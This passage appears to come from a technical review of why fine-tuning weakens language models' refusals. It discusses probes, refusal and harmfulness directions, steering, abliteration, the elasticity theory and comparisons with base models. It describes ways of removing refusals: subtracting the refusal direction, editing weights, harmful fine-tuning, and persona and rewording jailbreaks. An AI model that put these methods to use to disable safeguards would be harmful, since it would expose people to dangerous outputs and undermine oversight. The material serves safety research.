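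Up to about 200,000 tokens of training, the changes were mostly too small to tell from noise. Between 400,000 and 800,000 tokens, ordinary supervised fine-tuning moved the model clearly towards the dark traits. So did direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Two objectives produced no measurable drift. One adds a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The other, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines the supervised loss with a preference term:

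$$L_{\text{ORPO}}=L_{\text{supervised}}-\lambda\log\sigma\big(\log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

Here *y⁺* is the preferred answer, *y⁻* is the rejected one, σ is the sigmoid function and λ sets the strength of the preference term. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the supervised part anchors the model, but supervised training alone caused the most drift, so this can't be the whole explanation. ORPO may have changed the model less. After 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO solved 60.0% of the maths problems, compared with 73.5% for the one trained with inoculation prompting, a method in which some of the training prompts openly ask for bad behaviour.

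Vennemeyer and colleagues report that inoculation prompting also affected character and resistance to harmful requests differently: it made models harder to talk into harmful answers than ordinary fine-tuning did, but their characters drifted just as much. The evidence for greater resistance is shaky. Averaged over all amounts of maths training, attempts to get round the model's safeguards succeeded 10.1% of the time with inoculation prompting and 8.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, and the margins of error overlap.

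The drift should also be interpreted cautiously because the questions take yes-or-no answers. A model that became less decisive would move towards 50% and could appear to acquire dark traits it had previously rejected. The model's scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed fairly stable, which is evidence against general damage. But it would be surprising if correct maths answers taught psychopathy. Repeating the maths training and then asking free-form questions would show whether the model's character had changed or only its confidence in saying no.

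## Testing whether the model still recognises harmful requests

Behavioural tests do not show at which stage a refusal fails. A model might no longer distinguish a request for malware from a request for a sorting program, or it might distinguish them and answer both. Anyone who has the weights can investigate this by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

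Most of the evidence suggests that a fine-tuned model's activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so fine-tuning probably has not erased the concept of a harmful request. This does not rule out a passive loss, because the model may still recognise harm but have lost the connection between recognising it and refusing.

### Probes, steering and the refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer every token has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers use and add to. To build a probe, a researcher collects these vectors for some harmful and some harmless requests, then fits weights **u** and a constant *c* so that

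$$\operatorname{sigmoid}(\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf h+c)$$

is close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the others. Here **h** is the activation vector at a chosen layer and token. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one.

A simpler method subtracts one average from another. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is

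$$\mathbf v=\frac{\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmful}}-\bar{\mathbf h}_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

The result is a direction, and **v** · **h** measures how far an activation lies along it.

A high AUC means that the information is present, but the model might never use it. Steering, which OpenAI used on GPT-4o's persona features, can test this. The tester either adds a multiple of the direction to the activations or removes it:

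$$\mathbf h\to\mathbf h+\alpha\mathbf v\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbf h\to\mathbf h-(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h)\,\mathbf v$$

If the answers change, the direction affects behaviour.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests at the tokens after the user's instruction, which are fixed wording from the chat template. Removing this direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. According to *COSMIC* (2025), which builds on this method, activations at these tokens contain less of the request's content and reflect the model preparing its first word.

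The method finds the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. This works in the original chat model because it refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones. In a fine-tuned model that answers everything, the same calculation still produces a direction, but it can't represent refusal because the model never refuses. The tester therefore needs the refusal direction from the original model.

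### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Researchers often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues doubted this after noticing that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt template's closing tokens are missing, even though the models still process the whole instruction.

The researchers compared the model's activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the entire prompt. At each position, they located one cluster for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the requests the model had wrongly answered or refused. Harmful requests that it had answered were closer to the harmful cluster at the last instruction token, but closer to the harmless cluster at the last prompt token. Harmless requests that it had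 refused showed the reverse pattern. The earlier position therefore seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model is about to refuse it.

The later position may also represent harmfulness, and the model may have misjudged these requests by then. Steering helps to address this objection. Adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, but the two directions are nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Zhao and colleagues' slides. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No", so the correct answer for a harmful request was "Certainly".

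| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The first row is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that sounds like a refusal. The second row is more informative, because the answer should have stayed "Certainly" if the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful.

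In an online discussion of the work, a team member accepted that the direction may only produce the words of a refusal, without any deeper decision to decline.

### Recognition after harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a detector that uses the model's internal signal for harmfulness. It classifies a request by comparing the model's activation at the last instruction token with the harmful and harmless clusters. On requests that used persuasion to get around Qwen2's safeguards, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also still worked after fine-tuning that trained the model to accept harmful instructions, so a provider could use it to block requests that the model would no longer refuse.

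The detector is good evidence that information about whether a request is harmful survives fine-tuning. How much it reveals about the original safety mechanism depends on whether it works with clusters from the original model or needs new ones.

Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each layer of three chat models, one on the original model and another on the version fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless cybersecurity requests, repeatedly training the probes on four-fifths of them and testing on the rest.

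| Model | Harmful compliance before | Harmful compliance after | Late-layer AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 8.1% | 98.5% | above 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 97.0% | above 0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.8% | 97.5% | above 0.97 |

The AUC curves before and after training nearly overlapped at every layer, but the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests changed substantially. It rotated by an average of 54.4° across five models, including these three, and by 69° and 72° in the two Llama models.

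Both results can be true because a new probe can be fitted to the harmfulness signal's new direction, while the model's later layers can only use the weights they have. Suppose a later layer triggers refusals by measuring the signal along its old direction. If the signal turns by 54.4°, only 58% of it still lies along that direction, and at 72° only 31% does.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible loss. If the activations in both groups have the same normal spread in all directions, and a new probe along the new direction has an AUC of *A*, then a probe at an angle θ to it has

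$$A_{\text{old}}=\Phi\big(\cos\theta\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *A* = 0.97, the old probe would score 0.86 at 54.4° and 0.72 at 72°.

When a direction turns, the AUC falls less in real activations than the formula predicts. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions to small base models and applied them to the chat versions. In three of four model families, the direction turned by 17° to 39° between the base and chat versions, and the AUC fell by at most 0.010. In Gemma-3, Google's open model, it turned by 73°. The formula predicts an AUC of about 0.72 at that angle, but the base model's direction scored 0.922, compared with 0.979 for one fitted to the chat model.

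Despite its AUC of 0.922, the old direction detected only 17.5% of harmful requests when the threshold was set to falsely flag 1% of harmless ones. The new direction detected 75% at the same false-alarm rate. A refusal mechanism also has to avoid refusing harmless requests, so the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is more relevant than the AUC.

The AUC also stays the same if fine-tuning moves every request the same distance towards "harmless", because the order of the requests doesn't change. But later layers may trigger a refusal only when the signal passes a certain level, and most harmful requests might now fall below it. A tester should therefore apply the old probe with its old threshold as well as recording the AUC.

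Tian and colleagues give some further internal evidence that the path to refusal changed. The total probability of 22 common refusal openings was 0.52–0.92 in the original models and 0.03–0.07 in the fine-tuned models. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, they converted the activations of intermediate layers directly into predicted words. The later layers predicted a refusal in the original model, but agreement and code in the fine-tuned model.

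Guo and colleagues found that the refusal signal was still present after ordinary fine-tuning but was outweighed. Tian and colleagues' example looks more like a missing signal, although a list of the most likely words could easily leave out a weaker refusal.

The evidence from individual neurons is less convincing. Among neurons selected for helping to identify harmful requests in the original models, 44% to 55% became less active after training. We would expect about half to do so if the changes were random.

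### Why narrow training might disable refusals everywhere

The separation between harmfulness and refusal may explain why fine-tuning a model on harmful examples about one subject affects its behaviour on others. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between types of risk than refusal directions do. If fine-tuning mainly changes the shared refusal signal, it could weaken refusals on every subject without changing how the model represents each type of harm.

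In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 examples each from three harmful datasets, two about code and one general. The general dataset produced the highest compliance on all three tests of malicious coding requests, between 92% and 98%. This is hard to explain if the model learned only how to respond to the subjects it saw, but it fits both a general habit of complying and damage to a shared refusal mechanism.

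### Recognition after ordinary fine-tuning

Harmless training data might have a different effect. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this in Llama3-8B-Instruct. They obtained a harmfulness direction from the last token of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. To obtain a second direction, which they call the compliance direction, they gave the model the same prompts with a compliant answer and with a refusal, then subtracted the average activations during the refusal from those during the compliant answer.

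In the middle layers, the harmfulness and compliance directions were almost at right angles, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhang and colleagues then scored another set of harmful requests along both directions, before and after fine-tuning. The scores hardly changed in the early layers, but from the middle layers onwards the compliance score rose considerably and the harmfulness score rose slightly.

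The rise in the harmfulness score means that requests looked more harmless, because Zhang and colleagues subtracted the harmful activations from the harmless ones. They acknowledge that the score alone cannot show whether the model had come to treat harmful requests as harmless overall, so they plotted the activations using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups after fine-tuning. They conclude that the model could still tell them apart and that its greater tendency to comply explained the harm.

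The first part of this conclusion is plausible, but it is based on one model and on a plot, which is weaker evidence than a measured detection rate. The second part doesn't distinguish learned compliance from lost refusals. The compliance direction points from refusal to compliance, so a model that lost its tendency to refuse would also score higher on it. Comparing the score with the base model's would help, for the same reason it helps with compliance rates.

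Zhang and colleagues also use the compliance direction to filter training data, and a filter can work whichever explanation is right.

### Recognition during the answer

Probing the model's activations on the prompt may also be too early. Chua and colleagues instead averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer, using the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found a harmfulness direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and a refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers to the same requests. They obtained the harmful answers for the second comparison by removing the original refusal direction.

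Three attacks on a model's safeguards, none of which changed its weights, affected its harmfulness and refusal signals differently. Giving the model a persona in the prompt weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Having another model reword the request had the opposite effect. Disguising the request as a coding task weakened both signals. Once the model began to answer, both became strong under the persona and rewording attacks and moderate under the coding attack, but by then the model had started to comply and usually continued.

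Fine-tuning might produce the same delay. If so, a researcher who probed only the last instruction token could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the concept of harm, when it still recognised harmful content in its own answer. Probing the fine-tuned model's answer as well would help avoid this mistake.

However, the evidence from answers calls for some caution. The harmful and harmless answers covered different subjects. Once an answer contains harmful text, the model may be recognising that text rather than the purpose of the request. Chua and colleagues also measured each attack at the point in the answer where its signal was strongest, which makes late recognition look as clear as possible.

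The choice of layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and most distinct between layers 20 and 28. A tester who used only layer 12 could mistake a change in refusal for a change in recognition.

Chua and colleagues then used their findings to train the models so that both directions would become active together on harmful prompts. The main term in their loss is

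$$L=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{refusal}})$$

where each *p* is the cosine similarity between an activation and one of the two directions, and *m* is a target value. The loss is zero once both reach the target. A similar term covers the answer. On average, this training cut the success rate of four attacks to less than a quarter of its original level in both models.

This is some evidence that a stronger link between recognition and refusal makes refusals more robust. But the models also trained directly on refusals of harmful requests, so the link may not explain all of the improvement. The original directions gradually stopped fitting the model as training changed it, and the team had to re-estimate them at intervals. Directions can therefore go out of date even when training makes a model safer.

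### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

All these results depend on the probe detecting harmfulness rather than an accidental feature of the test requests. In two widely used datasets, for example, nearly all harmful requests end with a full stop and most harmless ones do not. Llorente-Saguer notes that punctuation alone would separate the two groups almost perfectly, and removed the punctuation before testing.

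Readings at the last instruction token are especially prone to this problem. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the harmfulness direction there in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the identity of that token explained the readings. When the comparison controlled for the final token, readings from models trained on the same data still correlated fairly well, with a mean correlation of 0.74. The position therefore probably contains other information, but a test that doesn't control for the final token may be measuring punctuation or a common last word.

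A model can score highly on a test for recognising harmful requests because of how the requests are worded, even if it doesn't understand harm. Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo*, report an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. They obtained AUCs of about 0.9 from checkpoints that had received almost no training and could hardly have understood what harm is. After another model reworded the test requests, these early checkpoints scored only about 0.6 to 0.8. The fully trained model still scored highly, so it had learned something more general than the original wording.

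An AUC of 0.97 on one dataset is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. The harmful and harmless requests should have similar subjects, lengths and endings, and some should come from datasets that were not used to fit the probe.

### Models that recognise harm and never refused

Testing a base model also guards against mistaking recognition of harm for a remnant of safety training. Llorente-Saguer tested 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families. Each family had a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" version, which is the chat model with the refusal direction removed from its weights. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to each model using 100 examples of each kind of request, then tested it partly on datasets that weren't used to fit it.

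The average AUC was 0.982. Within each family, the three versions differed by at most 0.013, so the base models recognised harmful requests about as well as the chat models did. These were small models, but there is no obvious reason for larger ones to do worse. So if a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, that is not evidence that any of its safety training has survived.

The abliterated models lost their refusals through a direct edit to the weights, with no new examples to learn from, yet their AUCs were within 0.003 of the chat models' scores. A model can evidently lose its refusals without learning to comply and still recognise harmful requests, so finding that a model still recognises harm does not favour learned compliance either.

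Likewise, in the toy model with two weights, a probe on the input that marks a request as harmful would score perfectly in all three damaged versions.

### Finding where the refusal fails

A more informative test tries to find where the path from recognition to refusal breaks. The tester applies a probe trained on the base model to the fine-tuned model, keeping its threshold, and compares it with a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model. If both fail where the old probe succeeded on the base model, fine-tuning has probably damaged the model's concept of harmfulness. If only the old probe fails, the information is still there, but the later layers may no longer be able to use it.

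Steering can then test whether recognising harm still leads to refusal. In the original model, adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request causes a refusal. If the fine-tuned model doesn't refuse, the tester can ask it whether the request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did. If steering changes the answer to "Certainly", this suggests that steering still makes the request seem harmful but no longer leads to refusal. If the answer doesn't change, the direction may be out of date, and the tester should try one from the fine-tuned model.

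One way to test whether a fine-tuned model can still refuse is to add the original model's refusal direction to its activations and check whether refusals return. Tian and colleagues steered the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B away from refusal instead, which raised harmful compliance from about 10% to 63% on 30 requests. This shows that the original model's refusals depended on its activations at the steered layer.

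This test is a practical version of the toy model's crude repair. The tester increases the steering until the fine-tuned model refuses harmful requests as often as the original model did, then measures how many harmless requests it refuses.

| Result of steering towards refusal | Likely state of the link | Matching case in the toy model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests and few harmless ones | Intact but outweighed | General shift towards compliance |
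| Refuses harmful requests and some harmless ones | Weakened | Training on harmful compliance |
| Refuses nearly everything | Mostly lost | Decay of the safety weight |
| Refuses neither | Unclear, since the direction may be out of date | None |

The toy model is only a rough match, because a real refusal direction also affects wording and may disrupt the rest of the answer. Steering with a random direction of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disruption. Evaluators should also read the whole answer, since the steered model might begin with an apology and then comply.

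A base model should be given the same test, ideally one trained just enough to follow instructions but not trained to refuse. Maruyama and Pace found that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining only modestly affected refusals in the final chat model, while directions from after instruction training affected them much more. This suggests that a base model can recognise harm before that recognition is fully connected to refusal. If steering affects the fine-tuned model in the same way as the base model, the connection built by safety training is probably gone.

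Even then, the cause could be either forgetting or training that taught the model to ignore the signal. The copy tuned on harmless data is a useful control here too. If the connection is just as weak in that copy, harmful examples were not needed to weaken it.

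## Comparing the model with its pretrained base

If fine-tuning only removed what safety training had added, the model should become more like its base model. Many developers of open models publish the base alongside the chat version, so investigators can compare the two models with the fine-tuned one. A fine-tuned model that complies far more readily than its base would contradict the prediction, because it can't simply have reverted to the base.

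### What to compare

The most direct comparison is between the models' predictions. The tester gives two models the same request *x* and the same partial answer *y*, then measures how far apart their probabilities for the next word *w* are, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w\mid x,y)\,\log\frac{p(w\mid x,y)}{q(w\mid x,y)}$$

Here *p* is the fine-tuned model's distribution, and *q* is the distribution of either the base or the original chat model. The divergence is zero when *p* and *q* are the same. On harmful requests, a model that is reverting should get closer to the base and further from the chat model.

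*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that the divergence between the chat and base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma along harmful answers was much higher in the first few tokens than later on. An average over whole answers would therefore mostly cover text on which the chat model never differed much from its base.

Refusal rates and style are easier to measure. A base model often refuses bluntly or claims not to understand, while a chat model tends to apologise and explain. A model that has reverted should lose its polite refusals and recover some of the base's habits, including rambling or repeating the question.

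With access to the weights, the tester can also ask how much of the change from base to chat model the fine-tuning undid:

$$c=-\frac{(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{chat}})\cdot(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}})}{\lVert\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means fine-tuning moved the weights all the way back along that line, and 0 means it did not move them back at all. The line covers everything the model learned as an assistant, of which refusing is only a small part. If the developer has a helpful-only version, subtracting its weights from the chat model's would isolate the safety update better. A low *c* is also weak evidence against reversion, because behaviour can return to the base's level without the weights moving back.

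These comparisons all depend on giving the base model the same chat format as the other models. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested the base version of Olmo 3 7B on 200 unsafe prompts. When its answer had to begin with "Okay", it gave harmful responses to 42.4% of them. When a blank line came before the same word, the rate was 0.2%. Depending on which opening they used, a tester could conclude either that fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals or that it had taught the model harmful compliance.

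The base model also needs to be fine-tuned on the same new data. If fine-tuning taught the chat model to give one-word answers, it will differ from a base model that wasn't fine-tuned for that reason alone.

### The elasticity theory

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that models revert to their pretrained behaviour. It calls this tendency elasticity and divides it into resistance, where a pretrained model tends to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, where a more thoroughly aligned model returns to that behaviour faster.

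Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a program for compressing text. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a text to which the model gives probability *p*, so likely text gets a short code. The average code length is also the usual training loss, up to a constant, so training a model amounts to compressing its data. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. They represent this limit by arranging all possible answers in a tree and assuming the model learns only the top layers.

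They then suppose that the model learns three datasets together: a large one from pretraining, D₁, a smaller one from alignment, D₂, and a very small one from later fine-tuning, D₃. The model's probability for each answer is the average over the three, weighted by size:

$$p_{\text{model}}=\frac{|D_1|\,p_1+|D_2|\,p_2+|D_3|\,p_3}{|D_1|+|D_2|+|D_3|}$$

Let *k* be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, and *l* the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two datasets, the theorem is

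$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

where Θ means "of the same order of magnitude as". If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, a little new data should change the compression of the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. Pretraining is the stiff spring, so fine-tuning mostly disturbs alignment.

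### Resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models, Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, on each of three datasets and saved a snapshot after each third of the data. They collected each snapshot's answers to new prompts. Then they trained earlier snapshots on the answers of later ones (forward) and later snapshots on the answers of earlier ones (backward), and compared the training losses.

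| Model and data | Snapshots compared | Backward loss | Forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Alpaca | First and second | 0.1589 | 0.2018 |
| Llama3-8B, Alpaca | Second and third | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama2-7B, safe answers | First and second | 0.2730 | 0.2809 |
| Llama2-13B, safe answers | Second and third | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |

The backward loss was lower in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. This is consistent with resistance, but some of the difference may arise because early snapshots give more predictable answers, on which any model would reach a lower loss. The comparison also doesn't include the base model, since the first snapshot had already been trained on a third of the data.

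In the rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues first trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep initial fall to rebound and the later levelling off to resistance, because by then the model was close to its pretrained state.

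The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, pretrained on more tokens (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion). With the film reviews, the pattern held when the team trained on negative examples before positive ones.

### Problems with the theory

The theorem assumes that the model learns all the datasets at once, but real training is sequential. Suppose the pretraining data contain 1,000 times as many relevant examples as the safety data, and that 35% of them are refusals, while every safety example is a refusal. A model that learned both together would refuse 351 out of every 1,001 harmful requests, or 35.1%, barely more than the 35% it would refuse without safety training. Real chat models refuse nearly all such requests because safety training came later and had far more influence than its size would suggest.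 Any training done after safety training has the same advantage.

A defender could reply that the relevant part of D₁ is much smaller because pretraining contains little text in the chat format. If so, *k* and the predicted difference are also much smaller.

The 2024 version of the theorem also has a problem with its signs. It defines γ so that a higher value means better compression, but the text treats a lower value as better. Both rates rise in the theorem, which by the definition would mean that new data improve the compression of both datasets. The proof also drops a term as large as the one it keeps. Restoring it, under the same assumptions, gives (up to a constant factor)

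$$\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\approx-\frac{1}{k^2(\alpha^2-1)},\qquad \frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}\approx+\frac{1}{k(\alpha^2-1)}$$

where α describes how unevenly probability is spread over the possible answers. The factor of *k* survives, but the alignment data become slightly easier to compress. This makes sense, because unrelated new data make the model less specialised in its pretraining text, which helps a little with anything else. The theorem therefore can't establish that alignment suffers most, at least when the new data have nothing to do with it.

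The rebound experiments have a different weakness. Their second stage trained safe models on unsafe answers, which actively teaches them to give such answers, so we would expect them to become less safe even if nothing was pulling them back towards their base. A score that falls and then levels off also doesn't measure the distance to the base, because training slows down once the new answers have become probable, and a share of favourable reviews can't fall below zero. A better test would plot the base's score on the same graph to see whether the models stopped there or kept going.

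Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive rebound without any pull towards the base. Suppose a model refuses with probability *q*. In the simplest case of their theory, the rebound force on *q* is

$$F=-q\,A+(1-q)\,B$$

where *A* and *B* measure how concentrated the model's next-word probabilities are when it refuses and when it complies. *A* is close to 1 if every refusal begins in the same way. The training data exert a second force, and the actual change in *q* is proportional to the sum of the two, multiplied by *q*(1 − *q*).

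With *A* = 0.5 and *B* = 0.1, the force is −0.47 on a model that refuses 95% of the time and +0.07 on one that refuses 5% of the time. Rebound therefore works in both directions, but more strongly against refusals, because they are more alike than other responses. In practice, refusals are very similar. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The force in this example is zero when the model refuses 17% of the time, and the formula doesn't include the base's refusal rate.

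Huang and colleagues observed reversals in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment, and a stronger rebound after training on less varied data. The formula simplifies by ignoring how training on one prompt affects others, but it shows that a fast fall after strong safety training is not by itself evidence of a return to the base.

### Direct measurements of the distance

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how far chat models were from their pretrained base after harmless fine-tuning. They trained two models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, selected for the largest gradients, for moderate gradients, or at random.

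| Chat model | Examples | Divergence from base | Divergence from chat model | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

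Within each model, the versions closer to the base were less safe, as the passive explanation predicts. This pattern did not hold between models. The least safe Llama and the least safe Qwen had similar compliance rates, but the Llama was still far closer to its chat model than to its base, while the Qwen was closer to its base.

The examples with large gradients also had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 for those with moderate gradients. Bach and colleagues attribute the large gradients to the mismatch between these short answers and the long ones the chat models usually give. Learning to answer briefly changes a chat model's style, and that alone could bring it closer to the base. Training the base on the same examples and measuring the divergence only on harmful requests would help to distinguish changes in style from changes in safety.

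Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients lined up with the direction from the chat model's weights back to the base's. In the last layer of Qwen, the average similarity was 0.119 for examples with large gradients and 0.104 for those with moderate gradients. The middle layers showed no such difference. They call this preliminary support for elasticity. But training moves the weights against the gradient, so under their definition of the gradient, a positive similarity would mean a step away from the base.

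A second paper from the same group, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. They measured the losses of three chat models on 330 harmful examples before and after training on Dolly. The losses before and after training had correlations of 0.85 to 0.99 on these examples, but only −0.06 to 0.55 on ordinary Dolly and Alpaca examples. (The paper uses "base model" to mean the original chat model, not the pretrained one.) They conclude that fine-tuning moved safety behaviour rather than erasing it. However, the pretrained base's losses might well correlate just as strongly with the chat model's, because some texts are harder for any model to predict. Without that correlation, we can't tell whether the fine-tuned models had reverted to the base's behaviour.

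### Base models that refuse

Base models can refuse harmful requests, so a fine-tuned model that returned to its base's behavior would not necessarily comply with everything. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted answers that opened with common refusal phrases. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Removing the refusal direction from the Qwen and Gemma bases nearly eliminated their refusals, which suggests that safety training had mostly strengthened a mechanism the base models already had.

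LLaMA 1 was an exception. It also refused about half of the requests, but often by saying that it did not understand or could not help, and removing the refusal direction made little difference. Its safety training may have changed the mechanism more deeply, although the model was also less capable and sometimes repeated the question.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found refusal rates of 48.0% for the base version of Llama-3-8B, 35.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 15.6% for Mistral-7B. To look for the cause, they selected under 1% of the neurons in each model and removed them. The models then refused at most 0.63% of a second set of harmful requests, and their compliance rose from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had much less effect.

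This is weaker evidence for a built-in refusal mechanism than it looks, because Yu and colleagues chose the neurons by an optimisation that rewarded the rest of the model for giving harmful answers. The selection was therefore a kind of training in compliance. Repeating the search on a single model also produced sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26%. But a base model clearly does refuse some requests, and it can lose those refusals.

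One objection is that recent base models are not pure models of internet text. Qwen's developers included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models in Qwen2's pretraining data, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's. Pretraining text from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 may also contain many copied refusals. Some developers now add refusals deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), adding safety reflections to the pretraining text cut a base model's harmful compliance on one test, before any fine-tuning, from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant cut it to 1.0%.

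Assistant text in the pretraining data can't fully explain these refusals, since LLaMA 1's pretraining data predate ChatGPT. Pythia 12B, another base model pretrained on data from before ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain format and all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were incompetent. People turn down requests in ordinary text, and a base model may predict that a polite assistant would too.

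Even if the objection changes our understanding of what a base model is, we can still use one in the same way. Reversion means returning to the state a particular model was in before it became an assistant, whatever its pretraining data contained. In that state, most of the models above refuse between a sixth and a half of harmful requests. A base trained on many refusals might refuse nearly all harmful requests, and a fine-tuned model that reverted to it would still look safe.

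### Models that go past their base

If a model that returns to its base behavior would still refuse some requests, then a model that refuses almost none has changed in some further way. In one test by Tian and colleagues, five models trained on harmful data opened with a refusal only 3% to 7% of the time. That is lower than any of the base models' refusal rates above, though the models and requests were different.

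Qi and colleagues (2024) come closest to a proper comparison. They tested base and fine-tuned models on the same 330 requests with the same judge. The chat models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT.

| Harmful compliance rate | Llama-2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| Chat model | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Chat model after 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Chat model after 100 identity-shifting examples | 79.5% | 83.6% |
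| Chat model after dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Chat model after database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| Chat model after school maths | 3.3% | 2.9% |

Llama-2 ended 20 points above its base after training on harmful examples and 11 points above it after training on identity-shifting data. Losing all of its safety training would explain at most 67 points of the rise after harmful examples. Gemma ended close to its base in both cases, and with 330 requests the small differences could be due to chance. After training on ordinary data, both models stayed far below their bases, so a partial loss of refusals could explain those results.

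The base models in this comparison had no new training, however, so some of Llama-2's extra 20 points could arise because a trained assistant follows instructions better. Similarly, a Gemma base that followed instructions better might have complied with more than 85% of requests, which would put the fine-tuned model below it.

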